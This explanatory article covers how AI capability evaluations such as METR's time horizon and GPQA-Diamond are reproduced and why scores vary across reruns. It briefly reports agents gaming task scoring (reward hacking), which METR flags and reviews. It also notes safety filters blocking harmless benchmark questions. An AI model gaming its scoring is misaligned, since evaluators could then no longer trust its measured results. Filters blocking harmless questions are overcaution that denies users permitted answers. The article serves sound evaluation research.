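# Reproducibility practices in AI capability evaluation: open code, versioned results and sensitivity analysis

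## What it means to reproduce an AI evaluation result

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores its attempts and combines the scores into a number, such as the percentage of questions it got right. An evaluation that uses the same tasks and scoring rule for every model is a benchmark. Many developers of frontier models have committed to using capability measurements when they decide what safeguards a model needs, as Kwa, West and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

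Reproducing a result means obtaining it again, closely enough, without simply trusting the people who first reported it. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced draft guidance in a notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". Reproduction is difficult partly because an evaluation has many parts, and a checker can redo one or all of them.

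The time horizon is a good example because METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests frontier models and created the measure, publishes both its analysis code and its raw data. METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs; an AI agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The model does not pass exactly half of all tasks at that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

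METR has revised the measurement more than once. It published its newest capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. METR has posted the run data for Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, alongside the run data for the previous version.

### From one task to a headline number

Kwa and colleagues give munge_data as an example task. The agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. METR rates the task at 56 minutes of human work.

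The task belongs to a *task suite*, which holds the problems, their instructions and their human times. The original suite had 170 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. The human times are also measurements, and they have errors. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or otherwise uses an estimate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the newer suite has 228 tasks, and only 5 of the 31 rated at eight hours or more have a measured human time.

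A language model on its own produces text. To work on munge_data, it needs a *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that let it run commands, look at the results and try again. METR chooses the scaffold for each model using a small development set, then measures the model's performance on a separate test set.

Evaluators should also distinguish the *model* from its *serving provider*, the company whose computers run it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record the provider because two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one may allow shorter inputs or store the model's weights at lower numerical precision. In *Making every stage of medical device document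 assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5, five times each and by two routes, with the same version and settings. The output varied between runs on 31 prompts through the developer's own interface and on 2 through Amazon's.

The *harness* is the software that sends out the tasks, collects the answers, has them scored and logs everything. METR built its own, Vivaria, and later moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The harness launches six independent runs for each task, about a thousand in all. In theory this takes a day, but METR says it takes one to two weeks or more with restarts, repairs and checking.

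The *scorer* turns each run into a pass or a fail. A program does most of this. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring (reward hacking), and human reviewers decide whether to re-score them.

The next step is *aggregation*, which combines the six verdicts on munge_data into one success rate. Because the suite contains families of similar tasks, METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a task from a family of sixteen counts a quarter as much as a task that is alone in its family.

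The last step is the *statistical model*. METR fits a curve to the success rates, which are high for short tasks and fall as tasks take humans longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To estimate the error range, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and runs and refits the curve. Many benchmarks skip the model and report a plain average. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue that an explicit model makes benchmark results more accurate and reliable. In January 2026, METR's full process produced a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

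### Three ways to check the number

Someone who doubts the 320-minute figure can attempt a re-analysis, a rerun or a re-implementation, which differ in how much of the evaluation process they repeat.

| Part | In a re-analysis, the checker… | In a rerun, the checker… | In a re-implementation, the checker… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task suite | reads task data from the record | uses the same tasks | rebuilds or replaces the tasks |
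| Scaffold and harness | leaves them alone | runs the same code | writes new code |
| Model and provider | leaves them alone | calls the model again | calls the model again |
| Scorer | accepts the scores, or re-scores full logs | runs the same scorer | writes a new scorer |
| Aggregation and statistical model | recomputes | recomputes | writes new code |

A *re-analysis* recomputes the published result from the original run records. It requires the evaluator to publish the score of every run and any other data used in the calculation (for a time horizon, the human task times and the task families). Preferably, the evaluator also publishes the analysis code. A re-analysis can catch any error introduced after scoring, such as a mistaken weight, missing runs or a bad fit.

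METR's estimates contained an error of this kind until March 2026. The fitting routine included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models (METR, 2026). METR removed the penalty's practical effect by raising one constant in the code from 10 to 100,000, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. Outsiders can also work on the same data. METR mentions that Gus Hamilton fitted a different curve, a Weibull survival curve, to its results.

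How much of an evaluation a re-analysis can check depends on the records kept. A checker with full logs can read what the agent did and score it again, while one with only pass/fail results has to trust the original scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment, the model version, the provider, the settings and an identifier for the exact version of the code.

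A *rerun* puts the same model through the same evaluation code again. The evaluator must release the tasks, scaffold, scorer and settings, and the model must still be available. A rerun can reveal dependence on settings the first team didn't record, as well as variation due to chance, which can be large. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 full runs of one 95-task configuration of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools. The agent could account for only some of that spread, because the scorer relied on a language model and generated new grading criteria each time, so two runs could be graded against different criteria.

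Rerunning shared code repeats any bug in it. Limited access can also prevent a full rerun. Only about 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, so an outsider cannot rerun the whole suite. METR itself produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. A model that seems to be available may still have changed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) argues that a model's name on a shared commercial service does not identify a fixed snapshot of the model.

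In a *re-implementation*, the checker writes the evaluation again from its description and sees whether the result holds. In principle this requires no code from the original team, but the description must specify exactly what each task demands, what counts as success, what tools and budget the agent gets, and which humans supplied the completion times. This is the check that can catch a bug in the original software or a result that depends on a choice nobody noticed making. If the results disagree, however, the disagreement is hard to interpret because any part of the evaluation might be responsible.

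METR's change of harness from Vivaria to Inspect was a partial and fairly controlled re-implementation. METR ran five models on the original tasks under both harnesses. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and 164. These differences are small relative to the confidence intervals. However, a task-by-task comparison found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and METR suspects that the Vivaria scaffold and prompts elicited slightly better performance from them. METR aimed to change only the harness, but the scaffold seems to have changed too.

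Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software fixes that has its own time estimates. They again found exponential growth in time horizons, but with a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the difference arises because the benchmark's time estimates may understate how long outsiders need for the easier fixes. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison alone cannot establish it.

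### Repeatability and reproducibility

The established terminology is confusing. In metrology, the science of measurement, *repeatability* and *reproducibility* both describe how closely repeated measurements agree. OIML, the international body for legal metrology, defines *repeatability* as agreement between measurements made over a short time with the same procedure, operators, equipment, conditions and place. It defines *reproducibility* as agreement between measurements made in different places, by different operators and with different measuring systems, possibly using different procedures.

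Computer scientists define reproduction differently from metrologists. Under the definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a different team *reproduces* a result when it gets the same result with the original team's code and data, and *replicates* it when it gets the same result with materials it developed independently. Until that year, ACM used the two words the other way round. If an outside laboratory runs METR's code and gets METR's number, ACM would now say that the laboratory has reproduced the result, and would earlier have said that it had replicated it. A metrologist would point out that the measuring system had not changed.

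Repeating a study that used commercial language models fits neither of ACM's definitions well. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), which repeated published studies of this kind, places its work in a "grey area" because the models change and the released materials are imperfect. It therefore uses the two terms interchangeably.

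It is clearer to say whether the checker did a *re-analysis*, a *rerun* or a *re-implementation*. *Repeatability* can keep its meaning from metrology, which is agreement among reruns by one team with one setup over a short period. *Reproducibility* can then be the general word for a result's ability to withstand any of the three checks, and a claim of reproducibility is incomplete unless it names the check. Requiring identical results is too strict. An older version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* asked for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with no difference large enough to change the main claims.

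### Reproducible and wrong

None of these checks can establish whether the test was a good one. Metrologists distinguish random error, which varies unpredictably between measurements, from systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging over reruns reduces random error but not systematic error. When METR prepared version 1.1, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game or the scoring function had errors. A faulty scoring function can produce the same wrong score on every run. Re-implementation might expose the fault, but someone who re-implements a task from a confusing description may well repeat the confusion.

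Results can agree perfectly without any evidence that they are correct. Suzuki also built a pipeline in which a language model assesses medical device documents, and it returned 776 assessments that were identical to the last byte across machines and days. The study did not measure whether those assessments were right, and Suzuki calls reproducibility "a separate axis from accuracy". Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had eight open model variants infer the structure of prompts, checked the results against reference annotations, and concluded that reproducibility cannot stand in for accuracy.

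The broader term is *validity*, which refers to whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure and whether its results carry over to conditions outside the test. Validity is a problem for the time horizon. When METR looked at issues in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the code's maintainers did, and the AI agents' performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon of 320 minutes therefore refers to how long tasks take people who are new to the work. Even if other laboratories reproduced that figure, a reader could still badly misjudge what the model would do for an experienced team.

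The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Even a valid and reproducible benchmark estimate only describes how a model performed on some tasks, with a margin of error, and readers must decide what to conclude from it. A certification finding, by contrast, is a responsible body's ruling on whether a specified system meets stated requirements. Standards bodies call the process that produces this ruling "conformity assessment".

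## Why a rerun gives a different score, and how much difference to expect

A rerun rarely produces exactly the original score. Part of the difference is chance, because language models' output is usually partly random. The rest comes from conditions that changed between the two runs, such as the provider's servers. Re-implementing an evaluation adds further differences, since the prompt wording and the method of extracting answers will probably differ slightly from the original. A checker needs to know roughly how large each of these effects is to judge whether the two scores agree.

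### Prompt wording and format

Evaluators differ even in how they run a simple benchmark. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 four-option multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organization, compared four public code libraries that include it. The libraries use different instructions and system messages, and their default temperatures (a setting that controls randomness) range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied over a similar range, so the prompt may have had no effect.

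*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects in a different setting. The prompts began with a few solved examples, and the researchers changed only the character separating them, trying 30 symbols and punctuation marks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no more robust than the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

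These gaps compare the extremes of 30 choices, so two evaluators who each picked a sensible separator would usually get closer scores. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all the separators, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 8.8 points. The models also date from 2024 and answered without long reasoning. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

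Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to how a question is written. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning, and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst alteration of each type. Typos and spacing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Extra characters around the prompt lowered it by 1.9 and 0.8 points, and paraphrasing by 0.4 and 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more sensitive than it is at higher reasoning settings.

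Someone re-implementing an evaluation is more likely to add a line break or rephrase an instruction than to introduce typos, so the figures for extra characters and paraphrasing are the better guide. These effects can still be large, as with Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell 21.6 points when extra characters were added. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so all these figures include some chance variation.

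### Sampling settings and reasoning effort

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and a sampler picks one. A higher *temperature* makes the sampler pick unlikely tokens more often, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. The *top_p* setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. A *random seed* fixes the sequence of random picks, so evaluators use several seeds to measure the effect of chance.

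Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured these effects for small open models on mathematics tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The test has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model averaged 84.9% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Changing the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top_p by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests as small as AIME'24.

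They also give the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is presumably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered problems cannot be much more than 9 points.

The amount of chance variation also depends on the model. In *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026) ran each AI agent three times on the same 103 geographic and environmental tasks, always at temperature 1. The standard deviation across runs was 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.9 points for DeepSeek V3.2. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a margin that suited Claude Sonnet 4 would probably be too strict for DeepSeek V3.2.

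Many current models also have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, tested models at several effort levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 91.7% at maximum effort and 79.3% at low effort. Claude Opus 5.5's scores at those two levels differed by only 1.9 points, and Gemini 4 Neon scored about 97% at both. If a published score omits the effort level, someone checking it can't easily tell whether the setting changed the score by 12 points or not at all.

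### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, which removes the random picks, the output can vary between runs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Servers usually process several requests together in a *batch*. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of additions in fast software depends on the shape of the computation, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token probabilities when it shares a batch with other requests.

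Numerical differences between runs matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs continued different texts from that point, so a long chain of reasoning could reach a different answer.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a single prompt on the open model Qwen3-8B, first alone and then in four batch sizes. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from the solo run starting at the 58th token. The outputs from the three larger batches matched the solo run exactly. The test shows that batching can change a model's output, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens.

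Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores vary when four open models run at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a widely used 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 and 1.04 points on MATH500. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviations fell to zero and 0.12 points. The two models that did not write long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on AIME'24 even in BF16. Longer answers give more chances for a near-tie between the two most likely next tokens, and near-ties were common in the reasoning models.

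An evaluator who runs an open model on their own hardware can compute in 32-bit precision. Someone using a commercial service usually cannot choose the precision, so they have to average over several runs instead.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* tested commercial services by asking a language model to rank ten candidate solutions to a problem, then sending the same 100 requests, byte-identical, at least 24 hours later. The model returned the same ranking 78 times, short of the 99 that the study had set in advance as its requirement. In a two-day follow-up, typical agreement was 80.5% between batches sent on the same day and 80.0% between batches sent on different days, so the delay was not the cause. Across four providers, typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

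The researchers also ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to give the same results whatever the batch size. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.3% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, and 10.75% of the time when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy use can therefore produce about as much disagreement as the commercial services showed, although this doesn't prove that it was the cause there. The information the providers returned with each answer was little help. One provider's version identifier never changed, yet only 88% of its rankings agreed.

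These percentages exaggerate the likely effect on a benchmark score, because a single swap anywhere among the ten candidates counts as disagreement. In the original test, the first choice was the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6% of pairwise orderings agreed.

### Provider faults

Many companies may serve the same open model, and Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in results. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced a lower maximum answer length than they advertised. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting was lost on the way, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Faults were more common with the newest model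 than with established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test new models as soon as possible.

Even the interface used to call a model can affect its score. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. The standard interface may support only some of a model's features.

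In its provider comparison, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then scored them as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for the results it publishes. An evaluator who finds and repeats failed requests should see smaller differences between providers. Kelly and colleagues had only 5 such errors in 58,752 runs. However, they also scored answers blocked by safety filters as failures, and the filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers, though the questions were harmless. A checker who excluded the blocked answers would get a slightly higher score from the same data.

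### Scaffolds and the compute environment

For agents, the scaffold often makes more difference than the prompt. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested ten models on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, with seven scaffolds. (They call these "harnesses", meaning products such as Claude Code and Codex.) For nine of the models, the mean scores with the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. No scaffold was best for every model.

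The size of the effect also depends on the scoring rule. GLM-5.3's mean score, which gives partial credit, varied by 8.5 points across scaffolds, while the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 13.5 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the best and worst of seven noisy scores will always differ, so chance may explain part of the smaller gaps, but it could hardly explain Qwen's 39-point gap.

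Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. METR's change of harness may have had a similar effect.

The compute environment is the hardware and software on which the evaluation runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME'24, average scores differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Some of this difference is again due to chance. If the standard deviation across seeds is about 6 points, as it was for one version of OpenRS, the highest and lowest ten-run averages from five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points. The hardware may account for only about half of the 8-point difference.

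Agents also need a working environment for their tasks, such as a virtual machine with the right files and programs, and these environments can fail. When OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, infrastructure problems limited it to 477 of the 500 tasks. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark, so the score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range. Epoch AI thinks the environment usually matters less than the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat on many tasks.

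### Automated graders

The simplest automated grader searches the model's answer for a pattern, such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. It may mark a correct answer wrong if the format is unexpected. Some benchmarks instead use a second language model as the grader, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader model can noticeably change the score. Such a grader can also vary from run to run, as LiveMCPBench's did.

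Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as their grader, then asked Claude Fable 5.2 to check the answers Gemini had marked wrong. Claude flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct, or 0.3% of all runs. That is reassuring, but the check could not find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

The scoring rule can affect a result far more than occasional mistakes do. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues count a task as passed only if the agent meets every requirement, and the best score on their main set of 93 tasks was 60.8%. The best score by share of requirements met was 89.6%. Someone checking the result who misunderstood the rule would get a very different score, and averaging over more runs would not correct the error.

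### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two runs can have nearly the same score even if the model succeeds on different questions. Humanity's First Exam measures this variation. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues gave each question to each model six times, then estimated how often a model would succeed on all 16 attempts at a family, four on each question. For example, if a model answers a question correctly in five of the six runs, there is a one in three chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct.

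The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter rule, they succeeded on an average of 86% of families, ranging from 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Small differences on a single try become large ones under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

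The 86% is still much higher than it would be if failures were spread at random. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top models did better because their failures tended to fall on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so most of its failures were repeatable. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions it failed on only some runs.

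Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed, so these rates do not describe everyday use. They do show that models with similar scores can differ in how predictable their failures are. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, points out that users can identify and work around the tasks an agent always fails, but cannot do this if it fails on different tasks each time. The researchers recommend running each task several times, and use five runs themselves.

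### How to judge whether a rerun agrees

The *standard error* of a score measures how much the score would typically vary if someone repeated the measurement. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated measurements. When the possible results follow a bell curve, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

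"Repeating the measurement" can mean running the model on a new set of similar questions or running it again on the same ones. Keller and colleagues define a quantity for each case. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark, and *benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions that are in it.

The two kinds of uncertainty can differ widely. Suppose a benchmark has 198 items, and a model always solves 150 of them, never solves 30, and solves each of the remaining 18 half the time.

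| Number of items | Chance of solving each | Expected number solved | Variance of the number solved in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 150 | 0 |
| 30 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 50% | 9 | 18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| **198** | | **159 (80.3%)** | **4.5** |

We first estimate the uncertainty about performance on new items, assuming that the 198 items are like a random sample from a larger pool of questions. In a single run, each item scores 1 or 0, and about 80.3% score 1. The standard deviation of these scores is √(0.803 × 0.197), or about 0.40. Dividing by √198 gives a standard error of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 5.5 points.

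Now suppose a checker runs the same items again. Only the results on the 18 uncertain items can change, and the variance of the number solved is 4.5. The difference between two independent runs has twice that variance, or 9, so its standard deviation is 3 items. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.9 items, so two single runs should differ by no more than about 3.0 percentage points 95% of the time.

A checker who used the wrong interval could easily miss a real change. Suppose the first run scored 80% and the second 75%. The gap is about ten items, more than three standard deviations of the difference between runs, and chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. Something else has probably changed, perhaps the model, the provider or the grader. But the runs may appear to agree, because the second score is inside the interval of plus or minus 5.5 points.

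Close agreement between runs on the same questions is not evidence of how a model would perform on new ones. Two laboratories might get scores within a point of each other on the same 198 items, and both scores might still overestimate performance on the wider pool of questions by 5 points.

The overall score alone is not enough to work out the tolerance for a rerun. A second model with an 80.3% chance of solving each of the 198 items would have the same expected score as the first model and the same 5.5-point margin for new items, but two of its runs could differ by almost 8 points. To tell these models apart, a checker needs results for individual items from at least two runs. The square root of the number of items whose result changed is a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, measured in items. In the first example, about 9 of the 18 uncertain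 items would change between two runs, which gives the correct standard deviation of 3 items.

Extra runs reduce the two kinds of uncertainty by different amounts. If both teams in the first example average five runs, the tolerance for the difference between their scores falls from 3 points to about 1.3. The margin for new items starts at 5.5 points and can't fall below about 5.1, however many times they run the benchmark, because most of that uncertainty comes from which questions are in it. Reducing it much further would take more questions.

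Epoch AI's results for gpt-oss had a range of 6 points, twice the tolerance in the first example, but gpt-oss may have more items that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The range also covers more than two settings, and the highest and lowest of several results tend to be further apart than two results are. Repeated runs under the same settings are the most useful comparison, and Epoch AI found that they varied by a similar amount.

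#### The bootstrap

Formulas like these become awkward when items are related to each other or the final result is more complicated than an average, so evaluators often use the *bootstrap* instead. They draw a random sample from their data, the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result. They do this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated results estimates the standard error, and the range containing the middle 95% of them can serve as a confidence interval.

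The uncertainty evaluators measure depends on what they resample. Resampling items estimates how much the score would vary with new items. Keeping all the items and resampling the runs within each one estimates how much the score would vary in a rerun, but this requires several runs per item. If items come in families of related questions, evaluators should resample whole families, because four versions of one question provide less information than four unrelated questions. Kelly and colleagues resample families for this reason, as does METR.

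The study of commercial services had a similar problem. Its 45 comparisons were between pairs drawn from only ten batches of requests, so each batch appeared in nine comparisons. Treating the comparisons as independent would have made the result look too precise, so the researchers resampled the ten batches instead. They estimated that typical same-day agreement was between 77% and 83%.

#### Setting the tolerance

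Ideally, a checker sets the tolerance before the rerun, so they aren't tempted to choose one that gives the verdict they want. But someone has to measure the ordinary variation first. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* required 99% agreement without first measuring the noise, and none of the four providers in its later tests came close to meeting that requirement. The paper estimates that a pilot with about 2% of the study's requests would have revealed the problem.

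A tolerance calculated from repeated runs covers only the variation present in those runs. If the original team ran everything in one afternoon through one provider, the tolerance does not cover differences between providers. A rerun through another provider may then fall outside the tolerance because of a provider fault rather than an error in the original work.

### What mixed models add

In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues suggest a more sophisticated method, the *generalized linear mixed model*, an established kind of regression that can handle results with only two outcomes, such as right and wrong. In a simple version, the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analyst assumes the difficulties come from a common distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates the abilities and difficulties from all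 the results together.

The report applies this method to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In the invented example, the formula gives plus or minus 5.5 points, whereas a single run's uncertainty about performance on those particular 198 items is about 2.1 points. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when there is too little evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

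A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard: Penguins in a Table, which consists of word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether arguments are valid. Their scores varied more from question to question on Penguins in a Table, but less between runs of the same question. If the sets were the same size, a rerun of Penguins in a Table should therefore stay closer to its original score, even though the two averages are about the same.

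The estimated difficulties help identify faulty questions, since an unexpectedly hard one may have a wrong answer key. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulties estimated for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

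The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. If the difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution, the narrower interval may be wrong. Mixed models provide some ways to check this. NIST recommends that evaluators disclose their assumptions, which anyone repeating the analysis would need.

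## Open evaluation code and what it lets others rerun

Evaluation code is easier to read and rerun if the original team wrote it for a harness that other evaluators already use. Two open-source examples are the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which METR now uses, and the older lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI.

### One question's path through Inspect

Epoch AI runs GPQA-Diamond on Inspect. It uses lightly modified code from inspect_evals, a public collection of evaluations written for that harness.

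The code starts with a *task definition*. In Inspect, "task" means the whole benchmark, not a single problem. The definition names a dataset, a *solver* (the steps for getting an answer from the model) and a scorer. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends that contributors load a specific version of the dataset, because the copy online may change, and give each question a permanent identifier. If the code shuffles anything, such as the questions, it should use a fixed random seed so that everyone gets the same order.

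The harness then inserts the question and its four options into a *prompt template*. Epoch AI's prompt has the model reason before it answers and requires the answer to be "Answer:" followed by a letter. It contains no solved examples, and the system message is empty.

In the *model call*, the harness sends the finished prompt to the provider with the chosen settings. Epoch AI leaves the temperature at each provider's default, which is reasonable but means the code does not fix it. If a provider changed its default, someone rerunning the same code would unknowingly use a different temperature.

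*Answer extraction* finds the answer letter in the model's response, and *scoring* compares it with the answer key. A response in the wrong format gets no points, which is why Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that guessed every answer and followed the format 60% of the time would also score 15%. With a more forgiving extractor, the same responses would score higher.

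Inspect saves the exchange and the score in a *log*, which Epoch AI publishes for GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, which produces 3,168 scored answers per model. Inspect first averages the repeated scores for each question, then combines the results across questions. A contributor can easily break this calculation by writing a custom metric that takes scores from the extra data attached to each answer. By default, Inspect averages only the main score, so such a metric will be wrong whenever there is more than one run. A checker could find that mistake by reading the code, but not by looking at a published percentage.

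When only one evaluator publishes its code, it may be impossible to explain why two results differ. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but developers often do not report their prompt and temperature, so it cannot tell which difference mattered. Epoch AI's own published task definitions are "extremely close" to the code it ran, but it has not yet identified the exact code version behind each run, which it plans to do.

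### EleutherAI's earlier design

EleutherAI's harness dates from a time when most language models only continued text. For a multiple-choice question, the harness can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers and select the most likely one. The model does not write a response, so there is no random sampling and no answer to extract.

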